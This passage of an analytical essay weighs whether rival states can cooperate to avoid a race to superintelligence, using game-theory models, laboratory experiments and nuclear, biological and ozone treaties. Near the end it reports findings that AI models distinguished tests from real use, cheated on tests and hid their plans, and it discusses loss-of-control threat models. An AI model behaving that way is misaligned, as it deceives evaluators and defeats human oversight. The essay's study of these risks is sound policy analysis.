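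When one state is well ahead, it can pause and still probably win. The state behind may race because it sees the pause as its only chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It suggests that the less advanced state may be harder to persuade, even if both fear the same catastrophe. The researchers also found that states pause more readily when winning brings less of an advantage over the loser, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built.

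The paper concludes that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, contrary to what critics often say, and that the conditions for one may be closer than people assume. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, though anyone can check the algebra. A bigger limitation is that the model treats the harm from losing control as a single objective number, the same for both states. The paper leaves differing beliefs to future work, so the model can't represent a state that doubts the danger.

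Abraham and colleagues found a similar threshold in a different way. In their model, two countries choose between a careful and a faster approach to AGI. Going first is worth *A*, going second is worth *B*, and a careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that hurries. If either country hurries, both bear an expected harm of *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and in a stag hunt if it is less. Suppose that going first is worth 10 more than going second and that a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that hurries. Hurrying against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. That increase is worth 2, so mutual care is stable only if the expected harm exceeds 2.

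In this model, one country hurrying causes all the harm, and the other adds nothing to it by joining in. So a country always wants to hurry if its rival does, however large the harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, and that the game would change if two hurrying countries were more dangerous than one. Whether they would be is partly an engineering question. A race between two projects might double the opportunities for a fatal mistake, or the outcome might depend almost entirely on the project that finishes first.

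When rivals play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation by punishing cheating in later rounds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out that the game would end once AGI arrived. In a version of their model where the countries choose afresh each round, the threat of punishment could keep both careful as long as AGI was unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brought greater benefits in the meantime. That threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. This supports Bostrom's advice to start cooperating early, and it also means governments may find cooperation hardest when the evidence of danger is strongest.

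Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. These models share many assumptions, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate pieces of evidence. The main assumption is that a country is a single, rational player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also competes in domestic politics, with an election every four years, and that its best move there may be bad for the country.

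### Experiments with groups

Researchers can also test whether real people cooperate when they all know about a danger, if the danger is small. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known such experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2008. Students played in 30 groups of six. Each started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund to prevent dangerous climate change. If a group's fund reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing everything, with a probability the researchers had announced at the start.

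When the chance of losing everything was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. When it was 50%, one of ten did, and when it was 10%, none did.

A player who paid a fair share of €2 a round in a successful group kept €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle risk and €36 at the lowest. Groups at the lowest risk had good reason not to pay, and those at the middle risk had no clear reason to. But half of the groups at the highest risk also failed, mostly by small amounts, even though paying was worthwhile and everyone had heard the same odds. Higher risk made success more likely, but these groups still had to agree on who would pay.

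In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when people are unsure about the danger. Students played in groups of ten, and each group had to contribute enough of its 200 chips to reach a threshold and avoid a catastrophe. Before contributing, the players exchanged proposals and made non-binding pledges. Most groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips avoided the catastrophe, even when they didn't know exactly how much money it would cost them. Cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200.

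The reason is the same as in the worked example. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and the others are about to provide their share, a player who holds one back brings on the catastrophe, so nobody wants to, and the game is a stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, one missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point, so each player has a reason to keep it and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Groups that knew the threshold also largely kept their pledges, while groups that were uncertain about it pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

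In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty. Theory predicted that collective action would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and the players' behaviour did change sharply around that level.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could no longer control it, which is much like not knowing where the threshold is. If the results carry over, governments could cooperate even if they disagreed about whether the outcome would be extinction or a lesser disaster, but they would struggle if they didn't know where the threshold was. An agreed limit, such as one on computing power, might help even if it were set somewhat too high or too low, because each government would know what counted as crossing it.

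Students who might lose €40 are in a very different position from governments that might lose everything. Governments also have advisers, deal with each other for decades, and can watch each other's data centres, which should help them cooperate better than strangers in a laboratory.

Other differences made cooperation easier for the students than it is for governments. The students believed the odds because the people running the experiment had set them, while governments argue about whether AI poses any such danger. A student who cheated saved a few euros, but a country that broke a limit on AI might hope to dominate the world. In both experiments, generous players could make up for a selfish one by paying more, whereas restraint by other countries can't make up for one that builds an uncontrollable AI.

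Governments also act for other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups played a similar climate game through elected representatives. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held out until fairer players covered most of the shortfall. This can help a climate fund reach its target, but in an AI race the same stubbornness would leave the careful countries making sacrifices without being protected.

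These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often governments would succeed. They are better evidence that people can fail to avert a danger even when they agree on it, want to avoid it and have every reason to pay.

### Trust or the threat of sabotage

The models don't show which of these games the great powers are playing. Two papers from the months around the Paris summit reach different conclusions.

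Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as those who want to race assume, they expect that a rival might attack an American project. They see only three ways the United States could avoid this, and a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing. It might hide the project, but one that large would be hard to keep secret. Or its rivals might think they could win, but a race they might win would leave no time for safety. If rivals can steal the research, the United States also loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

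They make a similar argument about control. An AI that could overpower every army on Earth would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. To gain such a lead before anyone else caught up, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Finally, whoever commanded it would have overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy in the winning country. This last danger should worry citizens, but it may not worry a leader who expects to be in command.

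In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. (The printed table seems to swap the last two figures, but the meaning is clear from the text.) With those numbers, a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. They therefore argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

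The same paper describes a harder case, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders think those two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it despite a 10% chance of human extinction. An agreement could change their minds only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

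The result depends heavily on how bad defeat is compared with extinction. In the worked example, losing the race was worth 0. If it is worth −10, the same as a catastrophe, a state with the serious view must be 96% sure that its rival will hold back too before it does so itself, up from 64%. No realistic inspection system could provide that certainty. With defeat still at −10, the figure falls to 38% if the chance of catastrophe is 50% whether one state races or both do, and inspectors might manage that. The argument that a race is self-defeating therefore requires the danger to be very large as well as real. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument depends heavily on the risk of war.

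Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more worried about loss of control and less hopeful about trust. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They think that if AI systems take over AI research at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They still expect some officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". By comparison, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere.

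Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium implausible. Armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They expect deterrence to hold states back instead. A state that came close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control or lost it, which would give those rivals good reason to sabotage the project. They could interfere with the training of a model, launch cyberattacks or, in the last resort, bomb a data centre. Knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and say that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

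If it works, deterrence solves the problem of the doubter. A state with the mild view expects 1.4 from racing alone and 1 from holding back. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, it does better to hold back when it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 29%, however little it fears extinction. Its rivals needn't fear extinction either, because fear of being dominated gives them enough reason to sabotage it.

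Deterrence faces serious objections. It works only if a state can see that its rival is getting close and can stop it without starting a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that developers might learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike, which they consider dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on Katzke and Futerman's work, warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. It is also doubtful that such deterrence already exists. In 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba publicly announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which he would probably not have done if he expected sabotage.

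The two papers agree more than they appear to. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of war may be enough to enforce an agreement, which is a form of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate and to allow some transparency into data centres, and rivals would have to arrange much of that together. The papers disagree mainly about what governments need before they will hold back. Katzke and Futerman think they need to understand the danger and have some reason to trust each other, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they could hold back without trusting each other, signing anything or believing in extinction at all. An observer who looked only for treaties would miss this second kind of restraint.

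## How states responded to earlier shared dangers

History, as well as game theory, can help show how much fear, trust and inspection governments need in practice to cooperate. Nuclear war, germ weapons and the loss of the ozone layer threatened people on every side, so rival states had to decide whether to hold back together. Not everyone who raised the alarm thought these dangers could end humanity. The cases also differ considerably in how much states had to give up and in whether one side could tell if the other was cheating.

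### The Baruch Plan

Physicists warned governments about the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about an arms race to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). By November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada were calling for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on it. Some Manhattan Project veterans went further and campaigned for a world government, a campaign that the University of Chicago thesis *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025) covers.

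In early 1946 consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of what became the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, since a country needs much the same mines and plants for reactors as for bombs. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history, they proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous facilities and hold a worldwide monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy. If a country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know its intentions. The authority would also have to do its own research, because a body that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognise a new threat, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains.

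Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. Baruch added specific penalties for cheating and insisted that no country could veto them in the Security Council, according to a history by Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Under the plan he presented on 14 June 1946, the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. Days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that states ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

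People disagreed at the time about whether the atomic bomb threatened all of humanity, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of a 2026 study of the bomb. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Zaidi and Dafoe found that international control had broad support in Washington, though some of it was tenuous or cynical. They say the administration lost hope in mid-1946, about when Baruch made his speech. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

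Even if Stalin had been frightened, he would have had reason to refuse the American offer of 1946. He would have had to open a closed country to foreign managers and end his bomb project, while the Americans kept their bombs for the time being and their knowledge permanently. Bostrom expected the leader in a race to lose interest in sharing, but here the leader made the offer and the state behind refused it. That is closer to the prediction of Roussel and colleagues' model.

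Zaidi and Dafoe also give reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies build most of it, and its dangers are more theoretical than those of the bomb, which had already destroyed Hiroshima. Countries also gain little from more nuclear weapons once they can retaliate after any attack, but there is no known level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. However, Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests conflict less directly.

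### The hotline, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen, without scientists having to explain it, how a war might start that neither of them wanted.

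Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, American officials had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. A hotline is about the easiest agreement rivals can make, because it costs almost nothing and neither side gains by cheating.

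A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on. Talks began in 1958, amid public alarm about radioactive fallout, but stalled over inspections. Because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake, the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for about seven visits a year, while Khrushchev, who suspected them of wanting to spy, offered two or three. That July the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished it in under two weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's explosions from a distance.

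The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fallout declined sharply, although France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the ban did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out about two thirds of its nuclear tests after signing, nearly all of them underground.

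The Cuban missile crisis also convinced Soviet officials that they needed more weapons. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. The crisis led governments both to talk and to arm, so a serious AI accident might bring rivals together but also speed up their AI development.

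The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, which neither superpower wanted. Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The superpowers gave up no weapons under the treaty, so it is better evidence that rivals can agree to restrain other countries than that they will accept limits on their own arsenals.

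Nuclear weapons have spread less than Kennedy feared, and only nine countries had them in 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors mainly checked the sites that Iraq had declared, so they missed a secret programme there that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes.

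### Reagan, Gorbachev and nuclear winter

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared in Geneva in November 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Each had publicly told the other that he accepted the danger, which comes close to the common knowledge that game theorists require. Two years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

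Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases and stationed some at the gates of a missile factory. Earlier Soviet leaders had refused such intrusive inspections for decades. The missiles carried only a small share of either side's warheads, so neither gave up its ability to destroy the other. The treaty lasted about 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

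Some scientists give much of the credit for the end of the arms race to research on nuclear winter. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Confronting the Threat of Nuclear Winter* explains that nuclear explosions send smoke high into the atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight and can bring winter-like temperatures in summer. Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the first detailed calculations in December 1983. If the calculations were right, a country that launched a large first strike could see its own harvests fail even if the enemy never hit back. A leader who believed the science would therefore have a reason to refrain without trusting the enemy.

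There is some evidence that both leaders took this in. In a February 1985 interview, Reagan compared nuclear winter with the "year without a summer" after a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act.

But Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, some 20 months before Sagan's paper, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated that the cooling would be much milder, but Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the treaty the following year. Gorbachev had other motives, including a struggling economy and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. He gave his own account long after the event, and statesmen have reason to remember themselves as moved by science and conscience. The research probably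 strengthened a fear that both men already had.

Shared fear of nuclear war was not enough to produce an agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory. Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating, but Gorbachev thought it looked like preparation for an attack, since a country with a shield could strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. The two men agreed on the danger and the goal, but not on how each side would stay safe while disarming.

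### The end of New START

Washington and Moscow later cut their long-range weapons through a series of treaties. The last, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Lewis and Stein note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that this left the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. They mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

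Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, on the Russian state news site Vesti, reports that Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Six months after the treaty ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) explained that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and quoted a source who said that no dialogue was under way. Mamrov also quotes Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, who claimed that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to draw on their reserve capacity and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. These accounts of an American refusal are Russian, but nobody disputes that the limits are gone. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman complained in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

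On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocks the leaders for recycling a vow that Reagan and Gorbachev had made in the same week 41 years earlier. The original vow came two years before a treaty, so it may be too soon to dismiss the new one, although Reagan and Gorbachev were already negotiating about missiles when they made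 theirs.

Governments keep nuclear weapons, which they agree must never be used, because they believe the weapons also protect them. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* argues that deterrence seems to make major wars rarer but would make the damage far worse if it ever failed. The chance of failure in any one year may be low, so each generation of leaders enjoys most of the benefit and passes much of the risk on to later generations. In surveys, many Americans and Russians say a nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, blames the strategic thinking of rival great powers, which has justified deterrence and obscured the alternative of putting humanity's survival first.

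### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up America's biological weapons, warning that they could have "potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. His warning is probably the nearest historical parallel to the worry about losing control of AI, because a germ that escapes from a lab may kill the people who made it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, followed in 1972.

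The United States lost little military strength when Nixon renounced biological weapons. Germs are slow and unreliable on a battlefield, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also worried that poorer countries might use germs as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, so a worldwide ban served American interests.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. States can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Ord compared the Convention's budget with that of a McDonald's restaurant. The Soviet Union signed the Convention, then in 1973 and 1974 set up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of a civilian drug industry. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory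 in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The Soviet leaders almost certainly knew that smallpox is dangerous. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention too. The treaty gave neither side a way to inspect the other, so this belief would have been hard to correct. Such suspicion is enough to end cooperation in a stag hunt. However, the Soviet government may simply have wanted the weapons.

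### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole. Its first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and governments soon tightened this to a full phase-out.

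Every country in the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped making nearly all of the substances it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Countries report their own production, but anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell soon afterwards.

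The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains the Montreal Protocol's success by its costs and benefits in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The US government had estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost. On those figures, cutting was its best choice whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States never ratified. He cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits.

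Sunstein's figures explain why the United States led, but not why countries with less to gain followed. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett attributes much of this to the treaty's design. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries would lose suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. Countries that might otherwise have been tempted to free-ride therefore had reason to join if enough others did. From 1990, richer members also agreed to pay poorer ones for the cost of switching, which helped to bring in China and India.

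Industry also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986, when it had reason to expect that it could sell the substitutes. No country was going to dominate the world by making CFCs. A chemical company could stop making them and stay in business, whereas a binding limit on AI would restrict a frontier AI company's main product.

### Sears's study of great-power responses

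Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, compared cases like these in a doctoral dissertation that built on the idea of "securitization". Leaders securitize an issue when they persuade their audience that it threatens survival and so justifies measures beyond normal politics, as many governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. In "macrosecuritization", the thing to protect is larger than a single state, and Sears focused on attempts to protect all of humanity. By his definition, an attempt fails if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

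Sears looked at ten attempts to get states to act on a shared danger. He counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole as at least partial successes. The failures were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. He studied three of the ten in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

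Sears's main finding was that consensus or rivalry among the great powers decides the outcome, according to the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Great powers can see the same technology as a danger to humanity or as a danger to the nation if a rival gets it first. Attempts fail when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger. Sears thought three things influence which view wins: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups leaders listen to and what those groups want, and what leaders believe about the threats.

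This explanation fits 1946 well, since the bomb had suddenly changed the balance of power and each side feared the other more than it feared the weapon. It also contradicts the books' theory, because it makes fear of a rival as important as fear of extinction, and a government can accept both dangers but act on only one.

The finding is partly circular, though. Sears asked whether states took enough action, and great powers have to agree before they take much action together. A stronger test would measure the rivalry separately and beforehand.

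Other scholars dispute how Sears sorted the cases. In his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sears's case study ends in 1972, just before that programme expanded. Belfield also suggests that Sears omitted a success, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) is harsher than Sears, finding that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. Sears completed his dissertation in 2022, before the first AI summit, so his verdict on AI does not cover what governments did there.

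### Conditions for success

The table sets out how the agreements compare. "Cost" means the cost to the great powers as they probably saw it at the time.

| Case | Did the rivals accept the danger? | Cost of restraint | Could they check? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | In part | Very high | Only by opening up the Soviet Union | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Almost none | No need | Yes |
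| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Low, as underground tests continued | Yes, from a distance | Yes, among its members |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Low for states that had the bomb | Partly, through inspectors | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, at least in words | Low for the United States | No | No, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Yes | Moderate | Yes, through inspectors on site | For about 30 years |
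| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Low compared with the benefits | Yes, from trade and air samples | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Moderate | Yes, until inspections stopped in 2020 | Until 2026, with Russia's participation suspended from 2023 |

Rivals accepted the danger in nearly every case, so acceptance does little to distinguish the agreements that held from those that did not. Agreements held more often when restraint required little sacrifice and states could check compliance. Neither condition guarantees that an agreement will last, as the end of New START shows. None of the agreements that held required a great power to give up something it regarded as decisive.

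These cases are famous, which is a poor basis for choosing a sample. Research that starts from existing agreements, such as the case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), leaves out negotiations that never produced one. Uchaev and Kvartalnov complain that scholars generally neglect failed attempts to have an issue treated as a matter of security. The sample also can't include a shared danger that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it. These omissions make cooperation look more common than it is. But the sample may also miss dangers that officials dealt with so early or so quietly that nobody remembers them, which would have the opposite effect.

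The rows are also far from independent. Most concern the same two superpowers and the same weapon, so it would be wrong to calculate a success rate from them. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even their well-documented case as roughly a single observation, and advise readers to learn from how people reasoned and reacted rather than from the outcome.

A small, biased sample can still settle some claims. The talks at Reykjavik are a clear counterexample to the idea that accepting a danger guarantees restraint. The missile treaty shows that bitter rivals can sometimes let inspectors in and destroy weapons, though the sample doesn't show how often they would do so.

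Comparisons within a single negotiation also help, because the leaders and the danger stay the same. In the summer of 1963, with the Cuban missile crisis still fresh in memory, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance but left out underground tests, which they couldn't. The comparison is imperfect because underground testing also let them keep developing weapons, which their generals wanted.

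## How far governments have accepted the danger

In most of the nuclear, biological and ozone cases, the rivals accepted the danger before they negotiated. It is less clear whether governments have accepted that AI could cause human extinction, partly because people count very different things as acceptance.

Acceptance of the danger can be divided into four levels. At the first, experts warn of it. At the second, a political leader repeats the warning in public. At the third, governments sign a text that contains the warning. At the fourth, each rival knows that the others believe the warning. Two worried states need the fourth level before they can safely hold back together, because a state that doubts its rival's fear will expect the rival to race.

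### The experts' warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but no leaders from Meta did, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

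People with quite different fears could sign this sentence, including someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. It gives no probability, doesn't describe how extinction would happen and proposes only that reducing the risk should be a priority. Bengio's panel noted a year later, in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), that the signatories did not explicitly refer to loss of control.

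Some critics suspected the company heads of advertising how powerful their products were, or of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. These suspicions fit Hinton and Bengio less well, since Hinton had just left Google, partly to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio worked at a university.

Other experts disagreed with the warning, and governments have funded a careful account of the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published less than two weeks before the Paris summit, said that opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published a few months later, also found no consensus on the likelihood,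 but it reported broad agreement that AI at the time was not capable enough to pose the risk.

A year later there was more evidence but no more agreement. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described models that could tell tests from real use, and models that cheated on tests and learned to hide their plans to do so. They still found too little evidence to determine whether such behaviour would lead to loss of control. They also found it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before governments should make precautions compulsory. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about a threshold made cooperation collapse. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, so a minister who waits for worrying test results could act too late.

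The report is an expert warning that governments commissioned, not a statement of their own view, and no government has to defend what is in it. Twenty-nine nations, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues explain that the independent experts had full discretion over the contents. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes it more awkward for them to dispute the findings afterwards.

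### Surveys of researchers

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%.

They asked other researchers how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. This narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers depend a good deal on the wording. The answers show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not how large it is.

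Two governments could accept the same estimate of the risk and still act differently. In the worked example of two racing states, a 5% risk justifies either racing or matching a rival's restraint, depending on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be.

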